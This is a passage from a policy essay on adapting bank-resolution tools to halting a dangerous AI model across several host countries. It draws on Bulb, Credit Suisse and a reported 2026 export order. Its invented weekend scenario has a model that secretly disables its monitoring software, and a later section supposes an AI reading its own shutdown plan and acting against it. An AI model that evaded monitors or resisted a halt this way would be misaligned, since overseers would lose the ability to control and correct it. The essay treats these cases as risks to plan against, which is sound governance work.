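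A quick sale therefore favours a large domestic rival, as it favoured UBS in Switzerland. The largest rival may also bid the most, since it gains from having one fewer competitor. Competition authorities often measure concentration with an index that adds up the squares of companies' market shares. Suppose five developers have 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of a market, and the smallest fails. The index starts at 2,250. It rises to 2,850 if the largest developer buys the failed business, and to 2,550 if the developer with 15% buys it.

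Under American guidelines from 2023, regulators presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. Either buyer would therefore need a defence, such as proof that the seller was failing and had looked for a less harmful offer. A developer that started looking only when its cash ran out might not have time to find such an offer.

An authority could also license the same model to two or three companies, because model weights, unlike a bank, can be copied. This would keep the market more competitive, but each copy would increase the risk of theft, and buyers would pay less for weights they had to share. For the most capable models, a single secure owner may be better, if it continues to serve the failed developer's customers on fair terms.

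### Bulb: a special regime outside banking

Britain has already used a special insolvency regime to keep a large company's service running. Bulb, an energy supplier with 1.5 million customers, failed in November 2021, when energy prices were volatile. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023) describes how the company went into special administration. An ordinary administrator works mainly for creditors, but the first duty of Bulb's administrators was to keep customers supplied at the lowest practicable cost.

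Officials had tested scenarios for the failure of a large energy supplier from 2018 to 2020. They had also written a handbook with templates for court papers and a funding agreement, but it did not explain how an administrator should buy energy. The government told Bulb's administrators to buy most of their energy one day ahead instead of fixing prices for longer. This saved an estimated £240.7 million, but taxpayers would have paid more if prices had risen. An AI developer's administrators would face a similar choice between renting computing power at short notice and committing to it for months.

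Bulb's customers kept their supply throughout, but the sale was harder. Advisers approached 77 potential buyers, and only Octopus, another energy supplier, made a final bid. The customers moved to a new Octopus company after 13 months. By then the six largest suppliers' market share had risen from 82.8% to more than 87%. The audit office put total public funding at £3.02 billion before repayments, or about £2,000 per customer.

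The new company could not pay dividends or lend money to the rest of Octopus until it had repaid the public funding. The UK government told a parliamentary committee that it intended to recover any shortfall from energy consumers.

A regime for AI developers could copy the duty to put continuity first, the ready-made funding agreement and the limits on the buyer. Switching would be harder, however, because energy is the same whoever sells it, while a hospital would have to test another developer's model before relying on it. Bulb's administrators also dealt with customers in only one country, under one court and one government.

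### Rules for critical technology suppliers

Financial regulators already oversee some technology companies whose failure could disrupt banks. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to have exit plans for outside technology that supports their important functions, and contracts that ensure they get their data back if a supplier becomes insolvent. EU supervisors also oversee the suppliers they designate as critical. They named the first 19 in November 2025, including the largest cloud companies but no independent AI developer.

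British rules that took effect in the same month as the EU's apply to suppliers that the Treasury designates. These suppliers must map the resources behind their most important services to the financial sector, test their resilience and prepare to end a service in an orderly way, including by transferring it to another provider. For an AI developer, these requirements would be the closest existing equivalent to a living will.

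These rules could help regulators find out which banks depend on the same model. This matters because the Bank of England's November report found that common technologies and providers were deepening connections across the financial system. But regulators could not use the rules to take over a failing supplier, and the rules provide no money to keep it running. A hospital that used the same model as a bank would have only the protection in its own contract.

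## If an AI system must be stopped for safety: applying the bank tools

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order from the American government that used export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two leading AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that the government cited national security but gave no specific reasons. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the order did not require a general shutdown, but it covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers in every country at once. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that access began to return on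 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

The episode suggests that a home government can quickly stop every copy of a model that the developer controls, if the developer obeys. It is weaker evidence that the government could stop a copy that somebody abroad wants to keep running.

### An invented weekend

A hypothetical developer with plenty of money has its head office in California. It runs its newest model in California, at a cloud company's data centre in Britain, and at a data centre owned by the government of a Gulf state. Hospitals in 30 countries use the model to sort test results. On a Friday evening, the developer's engineers discover that the model has been disabling the software that monitors it and hiding this.

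| Washington | London | Gulf state | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 6 pm | Friday 11 pm | Saturday 2 am | The developer reports the fault |
| Friday 8 pm | Saturday 1 am | Saturday 4 am | The US government orders a halt |
| Friday 10 pm | Saturday 3 am | Saturday 6 am | Host authorities see the evidence |
| Saturday 4 am | Saturday 9 am | Saturday noon | Host authorities issue their own orders |
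| Saturday noon | Saturday 5 pm | Saturday 8 pm | Other countries receive a warning |
| Sunday 12 am | Sunday 5 am | Sunday 8 am | Offices open in the Gulf state |
| Monday 3 am | Monday 8 am | Monday 11 am | Offices open in Britain |

Several Gulf states start their working week on Sunday, so the authorities have only 30 hours before the first offices open.

### Friday night: facts, an order and evidence

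At 6 pm, officials need to know how serious the fault is and where every copy of the model is. With a large bank, they could ask the supervisors who follow it all year, and its crisis management group (CMG) would already have met. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a dedicated oversight team for AI developers, modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for evaluators inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. Without such supervisors or evaluators, officials would have to rely on the developer's own account.

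Existing deadlines for reporting incidents are too long for this case. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several. A New York law signed in December 2025 allows 72 hours. The EU's voluntary code of practice allows two days even for an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Offices in the Gulf state would open before either period ended.

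At 8 pm, one authority has to lead, or the data centres may receive conflicting instructions. The United States is the natural home authority, but it needs a legal power designed for this purpose. Under ARI's proposal, senior officials named in law could halt a model's development or use, or recall it from service. Their order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The deadline for filing here would be 8 pm on Monday.

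Because of that time limit, if the host authorities' orders depended on the American one, a missed deadline in Washington would let the model restart in three countries. It would be safer for each host's order to last until that host had reviewed the evidence itself.

At 10 pm, the hosts ask for that evidence. The FSB found that in a banking crisis, arranging confidentiality and information security often delays communication with authorities outside the CMG. Evidence about a dangerous model could be even more sensitive than a bank's accounts, because a description of the fault might help an attacker. The members could sign terms in advance under which every authority learns the conclusion and the action required, but only a few cleared experts see the technical evidence.

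The June order points to another legal obstacle. A rule that denies all foreign nationals access to a model could exclude British experts who want to examine it and London engineers who have to stop it. The rule would need an exemption for them, which lawyers should write before a crisis.

### Saturday to Monday: hosts, other countries and customers

By Saturday morning, Britain and the Gulf state need orders valid under their own laws. FINMA drafted its order for Credit Suisse months in advance. An AI group could likewise prepare a short order in each country's language, leaving blank only the model's name and the reason.

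A template is of little use without a law that authorises officials to apply it. Britain wants an international agreement on safeguards before it introduces its own AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On this Saturday, British officials might therefore have to look for a suitable power in laws written for other purposes, or ask the cloud company to comply voluntarily.

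At noon in Washington, the group contacts the other countries where hospitals use the model. These countries have no copy of the model to halt, but their hospitals need time to prepare. Banking experience suggests that the home authority should contact them first. The FSB found that few host authorities had used its procedure for showing that a foreign bank was important locally. The home authority would do better to start with a list of critical customers from the developer than to wait for small countries to come forward.

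The message to customers is harder to write than the unqualified "yes" that Bailey wanted for depositors. A hospital that asks whether it can use the model must get an unqualified "no", followed by the name of a substitute that works that morning. Officials should also say when they will give more information. Digital Journal's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) describes the wave of criticism that followed the June order. An order without specific reasons would be particularly hard to explain to hospitals abroad.

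### Keeping older models running

Banking authorities use "separability" to mean how easily they can split a bank into parts that work on their own. The June order split Anthropic's business in a similar way by covering only two models.

In the hypothetical case, the older models would keep serving hospitals and companies while the newest one was halted. The developer would need enough computing power to run them. Suppose 80% of requests go to the new model and 20% to an older one. Moving all of the new model's requests to the older one would multiply the older model's load by five. But if only an eighth of the new model's requests are critical, moving just those would increase the older model's load by half, from 20% to 30% of total requests before the halt.

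An older model is a safe substitute only if it does not have the same fault. Both models might have learned the same behaviour from similar training, or the newer one might maintain the software that the older one runs on. Critical customers therefore also need an approved model from another developer, even if it does the job less well.

Customers have to prepare before a halt, because a hospital can't test a replacement model over a weekend. A developer could agree to keep each model available until its critical customers have approved the next one. This would take computers and staff that the developer would rather use for new models, but of all the ideas borrowed from bank resolution, it would probably do the most to make a halt bearable.

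### Contracts that oblige a data centre to stop

Suppliers have to promise to keep working during a financial wind-down, but to stop in a safety shutdown. According to the FSB, banking authorities often use legal powers to prevent suppliers from ending their contracts, and also encourage banks to put suitable terms in the contracts. The same combination of legal powers and contract terms could work for a safety shutdown. The owner of a data centre would agree to obey a halt order from a named authority, and the developer would agree not to claim damages for the interruption.

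Whether the machines' owner has a reason to resist a halt depends on how the developer pays for them. If it pays by use, the owner loses money every day of the halt. Minimum payments like Anthropic's would reduce that loss, but the developer would keep paying for the machines while its main product earned nothing.

A contract is less reliable when a government owns the data centre. The Gulf state could order the centre's operators to ignore the agreement, just as a host country can ring-fence a bank's assets despite the protocols on derivatives.

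### Placing the means to halt with the hosts

Hosts trust a bank's home authority more when the parent has placed internal TLAC in the local subsidiary before a crisis. In an AI agreement, each host could have the legal power, trained staff and tested arrangements to halt the local copy without help from California. This would protect the host if the American authorities were slow or wanted the model to keep running.

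Hosts normally need the home authority's consent before they use internal TLAC, but requiring consent makes less sense for a local safety halt. If Britain stops the model by mistake, British customers suffer most, and the developer can restart it once the authorities agree. The home authority should learn of the halt at once, but it should not be able to veto the halt.

A host country could use the power to halt a model as a weapon in a trade dispute, and each additional organisation with that power is another possible target for attackers. The power should therefore cover only the local copy. Host countries also can't check this power as easily as they can check internal TLAC, and would have to test it to learn whether it worked.

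### Rehearsals

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what happens if prevention fails. Mengesha proposes a public registry of emergency plans. An independent panel would write scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and governments would then file plans stating what would trigger them to act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans, look for gaps and improve the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

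In the invented case, the registry might show that the cloud company was waiting for a British order while British officials expected it to act on the American one. This misunderstanding would do no harm if it were found before an emergency. Such a registry would be more useful than separate plans that nobody had compared, though Mengesha's proposal is untested.

AI developers can rehearse more realistically than banks. A bank can't cancel its shares to practise a bail-in, but a developer could move its customers to an older model for an hour on a quiet day and then move them back. The exercise would show which customers had no working substitute. It should also include a night-time call to every member of the group, since contact lists go out of date.

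### Stopping a function instead of saving it

Bank tools that keep a service going, such as a stay or emergency funding, could also keep a dangerous model running. The authority could instead halt that model and apply the tools to the rest of the company, to keep the older models running and the security staff and investigators at work.

A halt also has the advantage over a bail-in that it can be reversed. Courts should not undo a bank resolution, but they could safely lift a halt order if the evidence turned out to be wrong, so officials could act earlier and on less complete evidence. This argument depends on users having substitutes for the halted system, because a mistaken halt that leaves hospitals without any working model could do damage that no later ruling repairs.

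### One remaining copy

A country that seizes a tenth of a bank's assets leaves nine-tenths for everyone else. Halting nine of ten copies of a model may remove much less than nine-tenths of the danger, because the last copy has all the same abilities. An authority needs every host to comply. If each host complies with probability p and decides independently, then:

chance that all n hosts comply = pⁿ

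With p at 90%, the chance is 81% for two hosts and about 35% for ten. Hosts influence each other in practice, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

This is a strong reason to keep complete copies in only a few countries, all with governments that have already joined the group and tested their powers. A large model also needs a lot of computing power to serve many users, which limits who could run a stray copy on a large scale. But neither helps if the developer has published the weights, or if a copy is somewhere the authorities don't know about. The bank comparison offers little guidance on a model that has got out of its developer's control but not yet caused a disaster, and Mengesha notes that companies' safety policies have no clear response to that case either.

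### Deciding when to act

An AI system has no balance sheet that could show it has failed. But Credit Suisse's capital ratio did not show that the bank had failed either, and the FSB reports that figures on a bank's cash arrive late, which makes it hard to decide during a run when the bank has reached the point of failure.

Governments agree on what a bank's capital ratio measures, but they may disagree about how dangerous an AI model is. Their cooperation could then collapse as it did in experiments Mengesha describes, where players could avoid a catastrophe only if they jointly contributed enough. When the players did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate.

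Governments could agree beforehand on which observations require which response. ARI wants each developer's safety framework to include the conditions for stopping, based on a model's behaviour or test results. China's cybersecurity standards committee already defines four levels of severity for incidents involving generative AI, according to Zhang and colleagues. In nuclear safety, the International Atomic Energy Agency provides a common classification of incidents, so governments do not have to argue about terms during one.

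The legal standard could still be too high. Under ARI's proposal, a court would uphold an emergency order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. In the invented case, the model has hidden what it was doing but has not hurt anyone, so a judge might well refuse to uphold the order.

The early trigger for bank resolution is a better template. A comparable test for AI would be whether the developer can still reliably control the model and, if not, whether it has a reasonable prospect of restoring control soon. A trigger this early would produce more false alarms, which Mengesha warns can damage the system's credibility. That risk is easier to accept because a halt can be reversed.

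### A host that would rather keep the model

Contagion gives a bank's host authorities some reason to cooperate, because a disorderly failure abroad can hurt their own banks. A government with a copy of a powerful model may see more to gain from refusing, particularly if its rivals have just switched theirs off. It compares its own benefit with only its own share of the possible harm:

the host halts if p × s × H > g

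Here p is the probability of a disaster, H is the total harm, s is the host's share of that harm and g is what the host gains by keeping the model. Suppose p is 1%, H is 1,000 and s is a tenth. The Gulf state, as host, then has an expected loss of 1, while the world's is 10.

| Situation | Host's gain from keeping the model | Host's expected loss | Host's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute | 2 | 1 | Keep |
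| An older model supplies three-quarters of the benefit | 0.5 | 1 | Halt |
| Same substitute, but the host puts the risk at 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.1 | Keep |

The second row shows that older models, besides protecting hospitals, make it easier for a host to comply. The third row shows why the host must see the evidence. A government that suspects the home authority of exaggerating may keep the model even if it has a good substitute.

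The figures are invented, and a real government would also consider its prestige, its security and what its allies might do. If it believed the model could give it a military advantage, it might accept no substitute. In that case, the most reliable remedy is to reach an agreement before the copy arrives, while the host still has something to gain from one.

### A system that might learn of the plan

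Authorities keep preparations for a bank's failure secret because news of them could start a run. An AI system might itself read the plan for stopping it, because developers use their models to write code and do research. A capable model with an aim that conflicted with a shutdown might then act on what it learned.

Secrecy alone would not be enough, because dozens of officials and engineers in several countries would have to know the plan. The plan should still work if information about its existence reaches the AI system. Much of bank resolution meets this standard, since the legal powers, the list of G-SIBs and summaries of many plans are public. An AI group could likewise publish its members, powers and triggers. It should keep operational details off any system the model can reach, and people who do not depend on the model should check the arrangements.

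This reduces the problem but does not remove it. A rehearsal is also weaker evidence if the system can recognise it as a rehearsal, so a successful drill would be better evidence that people and contracts were ready than that a hostile system would stop.

### Less hold over AI developers

A bank needs a licence to operate and relies on the central bank for payments and emergency loans, so officials can put pressure on it long before they need a court. American AI developers need no comparable licence. China has more control in advance, since companies must register their models and pass a security assessment before releasing generative AI capable of influencing public opinion, Zhang and colleagues report.

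The United States has some leverage over developers and host countries through export controls. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order as an escalation in the use of these controls on frontier models. ARI writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of such models on unspecified criteria. The government could use export controls more predictably by letting a developer place a complete copy abroad only if the host country had joined the group, signed its confidentiality terms and taken part in a drill.

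This resembles a bank regulator's power to refuse a foreign bank a branch, but the power weakens once the copy has arrived. The American government could still withhold new chips and models, though this would matter less to a host that could get them elsewhere. Mengesha also suggests giving companies with good plans access to public computing power or government contracts, and making companies forfeit a financial bond if they fail to act when their own trigger is met. A bond seems especially suitable for a data-centre owner, because it makes disobedience expensive without a trial.

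### Prospects for a standing group

Rival powers sit together at the FSB, and American and Chinese authorities have dealt with each other's large banks for years. No similar body exists for AI. The closest equivalent is a channel that the two countries agreed on in September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the White House's description of "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms it. The two governments also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November.

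A communication channel lets one government warn another, but it does not oblige the other to halt anything. Its role is roughly that of a contact list for a CMG. It would still be valuable in the hypothetical case, because China might otherwise misread a sudden American shutdown.

Official statements suggest that the Chinese government takes AI emergencies seriously. In April 2025, Xi called for systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. China's National Emergency Response Plan, released that February, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. However, Zhang and colleagues find that existing Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security problems and do less to prevent a catastrophe. The rules also apply within China, so they are better evidence that China would stop a Chinese model than that it would help another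 country stop an American one.

Britain has made the most ambitious proposal for an international agreement. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would rest on four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
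- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The first guardrail comes closest to a halt plan, but none of the four specifies who would lead a shutdown or what a host would have to do.

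Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown achieved for financial regulation after 2008, according to a Politico analysis summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). Brown hosted the London summit that created the FSB, but the leaders there had just seen Lehman fail, whereas Burnham has to persuade leaders before a comparable disaster. Enikos also lists as obstacles American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and very little time.

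In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress and for the United States to seek coordination with China on safety. His November essay proposes legislation based on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of progress. These measures would give an authority much of the knowledge it needs on Friday evening. However, they concentrate on domestic law, and Amodei still considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

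Lifland (2026) objects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Halting one faulty model is a narrower request than slowing the development of new ones, and governments that disagree about a pause could still accept it.

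A small group is therefore more likely to succeed than a body for the whole G20. It would include the United States, Britain and the few other countries that hold complete copies of a developer's models, and it could start with one developer and one drill. China would probably stay outside at first, but the group could warn it through the incident channel.
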